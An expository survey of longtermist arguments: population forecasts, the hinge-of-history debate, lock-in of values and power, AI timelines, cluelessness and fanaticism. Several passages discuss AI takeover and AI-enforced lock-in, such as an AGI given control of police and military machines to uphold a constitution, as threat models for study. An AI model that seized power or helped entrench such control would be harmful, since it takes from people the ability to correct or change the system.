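Thorstad argues that advocates should ask how many people will be born, not how many the Earth or the galaxy could support. The average woman had more than five children in 1965 and has about 2.3 now. Geruso and Spears's projection of 30 billion future people holds even if the average settles at 1.8, because anything much below two leads to permanent decline. Birth rates are also falling in groups with large families, and children don't always share their parents' wishes about family size, so these groups may not reverse the decline as some people expect.

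Thorstad applies the same point to a model by Tarsney in which humanity starts settling the stars in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on global health, and finds that prevention does more good if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3 per cent a century. Thorstad supposes instead that each settlement needs a thousand years to fill up before its people move on. Humanity then spreads about 20 times more slowly, and prevention does more good only if the risk is below about 0.15 per cent a century.

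Longtermists can reply that nobody can predict birth rates thousands of years ahead. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that the population will be as large as they hope, Thorstad's correction makes prevention at most about a hundred times less valuable, which still leaves a huge number if the starting figure is large enough. But such corrections weaken the case for prevention much more easily if the starting figure is 10<sup>14</sup> lives, near the lower end of the published estimates, especially if several apply at once.

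Thorstad also mentions digital minds, which people could program to want to expand and which might fill the available space when humans would not. He notes that anyone who values creating such minds might then put the minds' safety ahead of the safety of future humans, and he leaves readers to judge that implication.

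## Why the coming decades might have unusual influence

Even if this century is very dangerous, people alive now have unusual influence only if a given amount of money or effort does more good now than it would at other times. It might not, either because nobody can do anything about the danger or because people in a later century will face the same danger with better tools. In the second case, a donor today might do more good by saving money for them.

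Derek Parfit believed that the present is unusually influential, though he hardly argued for it. In *Reasons and Persons* he called the next few centuries the most important in human history, and in 2011 he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He explained that new technology was changing the world faster than ever and would soon let people change themselves and their successors. If people acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk he added that if there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe, this may be a critical time for the universe too.

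### What it means to be influential

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) made Parfit's idea precise enough to test. He measures the influence of a time by how much expected good someone could do then by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. The hinge-of-history claim is then that we are "among the very most influential people ever", out of an astronomical number who will ever live.

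On this definition, people count as influential only if they know about their opportunities. A hunter-gatherer whose choice shaped the whole human future would not qualify if they had no way of knowing it would. Influence also varies between people alive at the same time, since a poor farmer in the Central African Republic can't use the opportunities open to a rich donor.

MacAskill chose the definition because it bears on whether to give now or later. Money that earns 5 per cent a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the world economy grows one percentage point more slowly than the investment, the money's share of the economy also grows about sevenfold. Anyone who expects humanity to last for millions of years therefore has a reason to invest, unless today's opportunities are exceptionally good.

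### The low starting probability

MacAskill's first argument against the hinge claim treats each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. We can apply the same reasoning to centuries. If humanity lasts 10,000 centuries, as in Newberry's Earth-bound scenario, then before we look at any evidence, the chance that ours is the most influential is 1 in 10,000.

Evidence can raise the chance that ours is the most influential century, but people in other centuries will sometimes think they have such evidence too. Suppose there are 10,000 centuries, and people in the most influential one always recognise it, while people in one in every 100 of the others wrongly believe it is theirs. About 101 centuries then hold the belief and only one is right, so anyone who holds it has about a 1 per cent chance of being right.

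People have wrongly believed before that they lived at an unusually influential time. In the third century BC, the statesman Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals, calling the opportunity "the one moment in ten thousand ages". MacAskill points out that we notice the events around us more easily than those of the distant past or future. People who want more done to prevent extinction, including MacAskill, also have a motive to believe that the present is critical.

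The example favors the hinge claim, because the evidence in it multiplies the claim's odds by 100. By one calculation, a clinical trial that barely reaches statistical significance multiplies the odds of its hypothesis by about three, and MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about AI and pathogens deserve much more weight than that. The result also depends heavily on how many centuries are compared.

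| Centuries compared | Starting chance that ours is the most influential | After evidence that triples the odds | After evidence that multiplies the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 25% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.01% |

The first row matters most for decisions, since few donors could expect to pass money on for more than about a thousand years. MacAskill accepts that this narrower claim is much more plausible, but he replies that the usual reasons for thinking the present is special apply just as well to the next few centuries, so they don't favour spending now over spending in 2200.

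Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill is discussing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought humanity's survival was in doubt, but MacAskill's version includes a vast future population. If we knew MacAskill's version was true, we would know that humanity would survive, and preventing extinction would not be urgent.

Mogensen prefers to say that the expected future is vast, which changes the calculation. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this century is the last and a 90 per cent chance that it is the first of 10,000. If this century is the last, it is certain to be the most influential of those remaining. The chance that it is the most influential is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/10,000, or slightly more than 10 per cent. Dividing 1 by the expected number of centuries, which is about 9,000, would give a figure that is far too low.

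This reply successfully answers the claim that the starting chance must be tiny. However, nearly all of the 10 per cent comes from the assumed risk of extinction, so someone who put that risk at 1 per cent would get about 1 per cent. Also, if humanity went extinct this century, no later century could be more influential, so this one would count as the most influential even if its people could do very little.

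### Whether later people will know better

MacAskill's second argument is that influence has been growing. An educated European in 1600 who wanted to improve the distant future would have done better to pass their money on to us. They knew nothing about asteroid impacts, probably believed that witches could summon storms, and regarded slavery as natural. Relevant knowledge has kept growing since then. Scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and the ethics of future populations became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. If this continues, people in 2200 should be able to spend money better than we can.

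If we have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right use for some money, and later people will have an 80 per cent chance, it would be worth leaving the money to them even if up to a quarter of it were lost before they could spend it.

Mogensen finds this trend puzzling, because earlier people can affect everything later people do, but not vice versa. Past generations can seem less influential only because MacAskill leaves out what they could achieve by investing. It is unclear what he counts as investing. He includes time spent recruiting people who share one's concern for others, but apparently not efforts to change a society's values through its religious institutions. If investing meant any spending for the sake of the distant future, nearly everything longtermists do would qualify.

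Mogensen also argues that MacAskill makes the wrong comparison. Suppose a dollar did one unit of good in 1900 and does five today, whether spent directly or invested. Direct spending has become five times as effective, but there is still no reason to prefer investing.

Even if MacAskill is right about the trend, later people can use their greater knowledge only to influence outcomes that are not yet settled. The case for acting now is therefore much stronger if an important outcome will soon be settled.

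MacAskill sees good reasons to regard the present as unusual. Humanity still lives on one planet, so each person commands a larger share of its resources than they would in a civilisation spread across many star systems, and can communicate almost instantly with almost anyone else. Economic growth is also much faster than can be sustained over the long run. If the economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. People are more likely to invent a decisive technology while progress is this fast, though rapid change also makes it harder to plan for the long term.

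### How a window of influence opens and closes

A new technology can give people unusual influence for a limited time, in roughly four stages.

1. Nobody has the technology, and few people understand what it will do. Efforts to shape its use have little to work on.
2. The technology arrives. A few groups control it, and governments have not yet decided who may use it or how. Small efforts can change the outcome.
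3. Companies, armies and voters come to depend on the early decisions. Those who benefit defend them, so changing course becomes more expensive.
4. The arrangement hardens. Changing it requires the consent of people who would lose by it, or becomes impossible.

Nuclear weapons went through something like this. In 1946, when only the United States had them, it proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. A 1968 treaty recognised as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967, and it still recognises the same five. The arrangement became harder to change, but it wasn't permanent, since other countries have built nuclear weapons outside the treaty.

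The hinge claim is true in MacAskill's sense only if the last stage is far more durable than anything in history. Empires, religions and constitutions have all changed greatly over time. MacAskill has since become more open to the idea that such change could end. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot.

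The chance to influence the long-term future may also end before anyone has the technology to make an arrangement permanent. Suppose a world government can keep itself in power for 10 years. It could use those years to secure another 20, and then use those to secure 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

### How values and power could become permanent

Rulers have always wanted to preserve their regimes, but they die, and they can't choose what the next generation will believe. MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, could remove both limits.

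The most detailed mechanism is an institution enforced by AI, which MacAskill takes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A dominant government would write a constitution and train an AGI to understand and uphold it. The government would give the AGI control of police and military machines, store copies of it in several places, and regularly compare the working version with the original to check that its goals had not drifted. MacAskill likens this to summoning the ghosts of the American founders to settle what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on judges appointed two centuries later.

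Concentrated power would make this easier, because rivals are one of the main reasons regimes change. If AI speeds up its own improvement, a country with a small lead could soon be far ahead of all others. MacAskill thinks a dictator would be unlikely to give up power or reconsider what matters, because people who seize power tend to be unusually ruthless and a dictator never has to listen to a moral argument.

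Space settlement could make a distribution of power permanent even without a dominant country. The distances between stars may make a settled star system much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever first claimed a system could keep it indefinitely. Giving star systems to whoever reached them first would favour the groups that were strongest when settlement began, and auctioning them would favour the richest.

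The remaining mechanism is the design of new beings. Most minds in the future may be artificial, and their makers could choose what those minds want. A dictatorship that designed its citizens to love it would not need to spy on them. Democracies could cause a milder version of the same problem if parents and companies gave every new mind the moral opinions of the day, because moral progress may depend on young people disagreeing with their elders.

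MacAskill does not claim that any of this is certain. He expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, mostly in ways other than human extinction or an AI takeover. (By uncertainty he means the variance in the future's value, and he gives no calculation for the figure.)

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. In a follow-up, *Weak point in "most important century"*, he named lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could plausibly remove several causes of change, namely ageing, natural disasters and a government's limited control over its people. Competition between societies is harder to remove, because a government in complete control at home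 could still be attacked from abroad.

That competition might end if one power gained an overwhelming lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up space, or if defence became much easier than attack. Karnofsky is far from confident about any of these. He also describes a future in which competition never ends but its result is predictable, because the most aggressive and hardest-working beings gradually take over.

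He thinks most of his argument survives without lock-in. If AI is about to replace humans as the main force in the world, people alive today have the last chance to shape that change, whatever happens afterwards. That would make this century very important for humanity, but it would not show that today's choices will still matter in a million years, which the longtermist argument needs.

Karnofsky also notes that an open society will keep having chances to lock itself in, but may have no chance to reopen once it does. This makes lock-in more likely eventually, but it doesn't show that it will happen soon. The case that the coming decades will be unusually influential therefore depends on when AI will be powerful enough to make lock-in possible.

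### How soon AI might reach that point

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The best public models have time horizons of about 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, time horizons would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in a little under two years.

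The doubling time seems to be better established than the 27-hour horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. At the current pace, an error of that size would move a forecast by only about four months.

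It matters more whether tests of this kind represent real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap amounts to about a year and a half of progress at METR's pace, but Naam finds the gap is widening.

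Models also do worse where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a promising research direction takes this kind of judgement, so these weaknesses could slow the automation of AI research.

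There is already some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises an assessment that METR made inside Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this, because METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

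In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the assessment made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back. The distinction matters for lock-in because a country or company is more likely to gain a decisive lead if progress accelerates sharply.

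Forecasts for advanced AI vary widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes going, over three months, from expecting superintelligence to be most of a decade away to expecting it by 2030. Patel then hosted a debate between two researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives their estimates. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects an even faster change if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). MacAskill's 2025 essay cites an older forecast from the prediction site Metaculus.

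| Forecaster | Outcome | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Rapid self-improvement makes AI better than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Rapid self-improvement makes AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
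| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Metaculus, 2025 | AGI, on one definition | 77% by 2045, 90% by 2100 |

These forecasters are not a representative sample, and they are predicting different things. But even Erdil's median date is only 14 years away. Among them, the main doubt about the hinge claim is whether anything permanent will follow from very capable AI, rather than whether such AI will arrive in the coming decades.

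tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, proposes that people stop dating the future by what AI can do and ask instead what people can still do to shape the outcome. On that measure time could run out early, for instance if a government made AI development secret, or late, if institutions kept control of very capable systems.

### The window in biology

Biology has no obvious equivalent of a self-enforcing constitution, but a period of unusual influence would begin if people became able to make pathogens much worse than natural ones while defences were still weak. That period could end well if rapid vaccines, cleaner indoor air and early detection became so common that no new disease could spread far, or badly if knowledge of how to make such pathogens spread too widely for any rule to contain. Publishing a method is irreversible, unlike a bad policy on laboratory safety, which a government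 can change.

Scientists warned about mirror life early enough that a few funders could do much to prevent its creation by refusing to pay for the research. Refusing would achieve much less once many laboratories could do the work cheaply.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, points out that if superintelligent AI arrives later, governments will have more time to build defences, but more people will also have years in which to misuse biological tools. Its two researchers put the chance of avoiding catastrophes such as pandemics and war over the next century or so at 97 and 98.5 per cent if AI research is fully automated by 2027, and at 95 and 95.5 per cent if that happens by 2045. They describe these figures as guesses, and the differences are small.

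The biological evidence supports early action more clearly than it supports the claim that the coming decades are unusually influential. Better ventilation and faster vaccines would still be useful if people built them in 2060, but the world would be less prepared for any pandemic before then.

### Whether survival should come first

If this century could lock in values and power for a very long time, people who care about the far future might try to improve that future as well as ensure survival. Under Nick Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule, which puts survival first in a broad sense, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

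MacAskill and Assadi reject this rule in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They divide the effect of any action into two parts:

(change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe × value of a future without one) + (new chance of avoiding catastrophe × change in that value)

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the future would then be worth 100 units. Cutting the risk by one percentage point adds one unit of expected value. Making the surviving future 1.25 per cent better adds the same amount, since 80 per cent of 1.25 is 1. If people can affect lasting institutions at all, improving the surviving future may sometimes be easier than cutting the risk.

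The two aims can also conflict. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5 per cent worse for ever, by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. The future is worth 99 per cent of its full value in expectation without this government and 95 per cent with it, but under Bostrom's rule we should still choose it.

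Bostrom's defence is that likely futures may fall into two groups, very good and nearly worthless, in which case all that matters is which group we end up in. He suggests that any sufficiently good civilisation might keep improving until it was close to the best possible. The same conclusion could also follow if value has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would approach, or if the best use of resources is so much better than all others that any future without it is almost worthless by comparison.

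MacAskill and Assadi find none of these arguments convincing. An immortal dictator might never learn what was good, or might not care. If value had an upper limit but suffering had no lower one, even a tiny chance of a terrible future could make survival worse than extinction in expectation, so this argument doesn't support putting survival first. If different groups divided space between them, some might use their share well and others badly, so the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes.

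Another defence is that extinction is permanent, while the effects of almost everything else fade. This is a serious argument, because no institution has ever lasted a million years, but it is easy to see why extinction would last. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the lock-in mechanisms could make other effects last too, and they judge lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Someone who shares Karnofsky's doubts about lock-in has less reason to accept this reply.

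MacAskill also questions whether extinction would leave the universe empty. In his 2025 essay he guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there would be more than an even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He gives about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if we did not. With even odds for each, extinction would leave the region empty only a quarter of the time. If the replacements were as good as us, preventing extinction would be worth about 75 per cent less than it seems. The same reasoning applies to an AI takeover, because AI systems would probably build a civilisation afterwards, and calling that outcome a catastrophe involves a judgement about the quality of the future.

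The practical disagreement is smaller than it appears. A permanent worldwide dictatorship already counts as an existential catastrophe, so people who follow Bostrom's rule would also try to prevent the worst kinds of lock-in. The dispute is about changes that would make the future somewhat better or worse, such as the legal rights of digital minds or the rules for claiming territory in space. People who disagree on those questions can usually agree that extinction would be terrible, so it is easier to organise efforts to prevent it. MacAskill and Assadi still think reducing existential risk is important, and object only to making it the sole priority.

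### Whether an earlier deadline means more influence

Forethought's research note disputes the claim that, if superintelligence might arrive within a few years, effort now matters more than it ever will again. The argument for the claim is that few people are prepared and the risk of a takeover would probably be higher. But if superintelligence arrives later, people have more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem.

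The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. The two researchers estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future if AI does not take over, for each of three possible dates when AI research becomes fully automated.

| Full automation of AI research by | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 21% | 4.4% |
| 2035 | 27% | 6.8% |
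| 2045 | 14% | 4.3% |

The early date scores worse than 2035 mainly because a sudden change would make it easier for a few people to seize power, and the late date does so mainly because the researchers expect authoritarian countries, especially China, to have more influence by then. On these numbers, someone would have to reduce the risk of a takeover by 29 to 54 per cent more in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 one to do the same amount of good.

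The researchers think that people who can start work on AI safety immediately may well meet that threshold, because they can achieve much more if automation comes soon. Funders probably can't, since spending billions of dollars well in a year or two is hard. Efforts to improve the future in other ways may do the most good if automation comes after 2035, when humanity is more likely to avoid an AI takeover.

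The two researchers differ about fivefold on the 2027 figure, and they admit that estimating on a different day could have changed which date came out best. Their more durable point is that greater urgency doesn't always mean greater influence. Someone with one year to prepare may face more danger than someone with ten and still be able to do less about it.

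## Acting on small probabilities and uncertain effects

A donor with $10,000 can buy bed nets, and researchers have measured in trials how much these reduce malaria. The donor could instead fund work to prevent an existential catastrophe. That catastrophe may never happen anyway, and if it were going to happen, the money would almost certainly not prevent it. Even someone who accepts that the risks are high and the stakes enormous needs a reason to fund this work instead of bed nets.

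### What the calculations assume

Asteroid detection offers the firmest evidence that people can work on an existential risk and know roughly how much good it does. By 2012, NASA had spent $71 million on its Spaceguard Survey and was tracking more than 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. Greaves and MacAskill estimate the value of finding the remaining large ones, then apply similar arithmetic to pandemics and AI. For comparison, bed nets save about 0.025 lives for every $100 spent.

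| Work | Spending | Risk of catastrophe in the next century | Assumed share of that risk removed | Lives saved per $100, with 10<sup>14</sup> future lives | Lives saved per $100, with 10<sup>24</sup> future lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding large asteroids | $1.2 billion | 1 in 15 billion | 5% | 0.00003 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems | $250 billion | 1 in 22,000 | 1% | 0.02 | 200 million |
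| AI safety | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 100 | 1 trillion |

The pandemic row uses the health programme discussed earlier. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) bases the programme's cost on keeping the world's health systems up to minimum international standards for a century. The World Bank had estimated that this would prevent at least 20 per cent of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed it would reduce existential risk by only 1 per cent, because anyone designing a pathogen that could end humanity would probably design it to overcome medical countermeasures.

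Their lowest cost, the 12.5 cents per year of life mentioned earlier, is $250 billion / (0.02 × 10<sup>16</sup> × 0.01), where 10<sup>16</sup> is the number of years of life at stake and 0.02 is the 2 per cent risk from the 2008 Oxford survey. Their model of accidents and misuse in pathogen research gave a cost of $31 to $1,600 per year of life. A third method gave $18 to $50 by extrapolating from past wars and terrorist attacks, which become rarer in a fairly regular way as the death toll rises.

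Saving a year of life therefore costs about 13,000 times more at the lowest of these risks than at the highest. Discounting future lives at 5 per cent a year has a similar effect, raising the lowest cost from 12.5 cents to $1,300. Millett and Snyder-Beattie never vary their assumption that better health systems would cut the risk by 1 per cent, although the costs depend on it just as directly. If the cut were only 0.01 per cent, every cost would be a hundred times higher.

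In Greaves and MacAskill's table, the number of future lives has by far the largest effect, since their estimates of it differ by a factor of ten billion. But each estimate applies equally to every row, so it doesn't affect the choice between asteroids and AI. That choice depends on the size of each risk and how much of it the money removes.

Greaves and MacAskill give one set of numbers on which spending on AI safety would do less good than spending the same money on bed nets: 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, a 0.001 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe, and $1 billion that removes 0.001 per cent of that risk. They consider this combination unreasonable. They have some evidence that the risk figure is too low, since even the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI is 380 times higher. They have much less evidence about what the money would achieve, because nobody can observe whether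 it prevented a catastrophe.

They also point out that people unsure what works could pay for research to find out, or save the money for later. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, and two centuries later the two funds together held about $7 million. A sceptic would have to be nearly certain that no useful project exists now or ever will to claim that nothing can be done. This is a good answer to complete pessimism, but it doesn't help a donor judge a particular project.

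### When side effects could outweigh the intended ones

A project might also do harm. Suppose you go shopping today instead of tomorrow and slightly delay a few other drivers. As in the non-identity problem, this could change which children are born and, within a few centuries, who exists across much of the world. One of those people could become a tyrant or prevent a war. These effects matter far more than the shopping itself, and you have no idea whether they are good or bad, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

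James Lenman argued in 2000 that our cluelessness about the long-run effects of our actions undermines any attempt to judge them by their overall consequences. Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that in everyday choices the unknown effects cancel out in expectation, because you have no more reason to think that shopping today will lead to the birth of a tyrant than that shopping tomorrow will.

That reply doesn't cover cases where we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions, as we often do with safety work. Researchers developed methods for training language models on human feedback partly to make AI safer. Those methods also helped turn the models into popular products, which attracted money for building more powerful ones. A public warning about a biological danger lets funders and regulators act, but a would-be attacker may also learn from it what to look for. And limiting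 the best AI models to a few trusted users could help those users seize power.

In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, Thorstad said he doubts that the projects donors fund do much to reduce existential risk, and that some have been harmful. He thinks lobbying over existential risk from AI provoked a backlash against all AI regulation. As a result, in his view, a California bill failed and more immediate problems, such as fraud and deepfake pornography, went without the rules they needed. Pierson answered that those problems seem to get plenty of attention. California passed a narrower AI safety law in 2025, so any backlash there did not last. But Thorstad's example shows how hard it is to tell, even afterwards, whether a campaign helped.

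Greaves and MacAskill say it would be too pessimistic to think that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That is probably true of the field, but the benefit depends on how much more likely the work is to succeed than to backfire. Suppose spending $1 billion has a 10 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 9 in a million chance of causing one. It would then reduce net risk by one in a million, a tenth of the figure used to produce their table. If the chance of causing a catastrophe were instead 11 in a million, the spending would do more harm than good, and no available evidence could distinguish the two cases.

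Some philosophers conclude that people should use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If the range includes both of those cases, neither spending the money nor keeping it is clearly better. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range is wide enough to undermine the case for AI safety, though they are less sure of this than of their judgement about single numbers.

Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, offer a reason to expect side effects to be bad on balance. It is easier to harm than to benefit, so an accidental effect is more likely to be harmful. This supports choosing projects with few ways to go wrong, such as cleaner indoor air, over ambitious attempts to steer governments. It doesn't clearly support doing nothing, because other people's projects also have accidental effects, and safety work aims to prevent some of them.

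There may also be important considerations that nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would have known nothing of the benefits of modern science and might have tried to help the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. They reply that people can only act on the evidence they have, and can set aside some probability for what they have missed. That reply explains why the medieval longtermists need not have been irrational, but it gives us little confidence that our own efforts will turn out better.

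Cluelessness applies to bed nets too, because saving a child's life affects population and economic growth for centuries in ways we can't predict. Greaves and MacAskill leave those effects out of their comparison. Anyone who thinks unpredictable effects should stop us from funding AI safety has to explain why such effects shouldn't also stop us from buying nets.

### How a difference fades over time

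Even a project that works may make no lasting difference. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney built the space settlement model mentioned earlier to test this worry. He compares spending $1 million on health in poor countries, which gives people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life, with spending it on preventing extinction, which slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

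To estimate by how much, he supposes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they could raise humanity's chance of survival by at least one percentage point. The $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. He deliberately keeps this estimate low, since the first efforts to solve a problem usually achieve more than later ones.

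After those thousand years, a later catastrophe could wipe out whatever difference the money made, as could the rise of another civilisation if humanity had died out. If such events happen at a rate of r a year, the chance that the difference lasts t years is e<sup>−rt</sup>. At a rate of one in 10,000 a year, the difference has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years but only about a 0.005 per cent chance of lasting 100,000.

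The expected value of prevention is 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> times the sum, over all future years, of the value of having a civilisation in that year multiplied by the chance that the difference has lasted until then. The table gives this as a multiple of the health programme's value.

| Yearly rate of events that wipe out the difference | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity spreads through space |
|---|---|---|
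| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

If humanity stays on Earth, prevention is the better choice only when the rate is below about 1.2 in 100 million a year, a very demanding threshold. If humanity spreads through space, a rate below about 1.35 in 10,000 a year is enough. In that case, making the rate ten times lower can make prevention 10,000 times more valuable, because people have ten times as long to enjoy a region ten times larger in each of three dimensions.

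The Earth-bound result depends heavily on Tarsney's pessimistic inputs. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system one day contained a hundred times as much wellbeing as the Earth does now, prevention would be the better choice as long as the rate was below about 0.6 per cent a year.

Tarsney then asks what happens if people are unsure which column and row they are in. Suppose they think there is only a one in a thousand chance that humanity will spread through space and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that the rate will be as low as one in a million a year. The chance of both is one in a million, but in that case prevention is 47 million times as valuable as the health programme. This possibility alone adds 47 times the programme's value to the expected value of prevention, which is enough to make prevention the better choice by expected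 value.

If there is also a one in a million chance that future civilisations will use the whole output of stars to run digital minds, prevention becomes worth more than 100 billion times as much as the health programme. But nearly all of that value comes from futures with a combined probability of one in a trillion. One of the paper's reviewers thought some of the more extravagant assumptions might deserve a probability as low as 10<sup>−1000</sup>, which would remove them from the calculation. Tarsney finds that overconfident, though he admits the evidence doesn't settle it.

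He concludes that the difficulty of making a lasting difference is a serious problem for longtermism but does not defeat it. People willing to maximise expected value, however small the odds, should still put prevention first. But for those with gloomier views of the future, the case for doing so may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

### A minute chance of a vast gain

Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the problem with a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation (10<sup>18</sup>/10<sup>12</sup>), a thousand times as many as the safe option. But if you take it, the thousand people will almost certainly die and no one else will be saved.

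Maximizing expected value is easiest to defend when people face similar choices so often that the gains and losses average out. When the probability of winning is very small, this can take far too long. Someone who took a one-in-a-trillion gamble every second would wait about 32,000 years, on average, for a single win.

In this debate, fanaticism is the view that a large enough prize can justify giving up a guaranteed good for a gamble, however small the chance of winning. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no limit on the value of an outcome is committed to this view. Such a person could also fall victim to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for their wallet. If they think there is any chance that the promise is true, the stranger can raise the reward until they hand over the wallet.

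The obvious remedy is to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter in 1714. This is intuitively appealing, and it avoids decisions that depend on whether an unprecedented event has a probability of 10<sup>−12</sup> or 10<sup>−15</sup>. Nobody can tell which is right, so such decisions are little better than guesses.

But ignoring every probability below a fixed cut-off leads to absurd results. Suppose the cut-off is one in a million and your town has a 10 per cent chance of flooding. If you divide the possible floods into 200,000 equally likely depths, each has a probability of one in two million, so you would ignore them all. Small risks also add up. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and someone who ignored that risk on a million such trips would probably die on one of them.

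A better version ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes of each option, up to some total probability such as 0.01 per cent. Dividing the floods more finely then makes no difference. Another approach limits how valuable any outcome can be, so that none is valuable enough to make up for minute odds.

Any such view faces a puzzle that Greaves and MacAskill take from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. It starts with a thousand lives saved for certain, then repeatedly lowers the chance of success by 1 per cent of its current value while making the number of lives at stake a thousand times larger. Each change looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 of them the chance of success is one in a trillion. Someone who rejects the final gamble must therefore either refuse one of these changes, however many more lives it could save, or hold that a series of improvements can leave things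 worse.

Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) adds that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on distant events they can't affect. If value has an upper limit, for example, saving a life adds less when the world has already contained more happy people. A donor choosing between charities today might then need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Other philosophers have challenged this argument, and Wilkinson defends it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

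Greaves and MacAskill think that fanaticism is one of the most plausible reasons why their argument might fail, and that research on alternatives to expected value is at too early a stage to settle the question. They lean towards trusting expected value, partly because psychologists have found that people handle very small probabilities badly.

### A large risk and a small contribution

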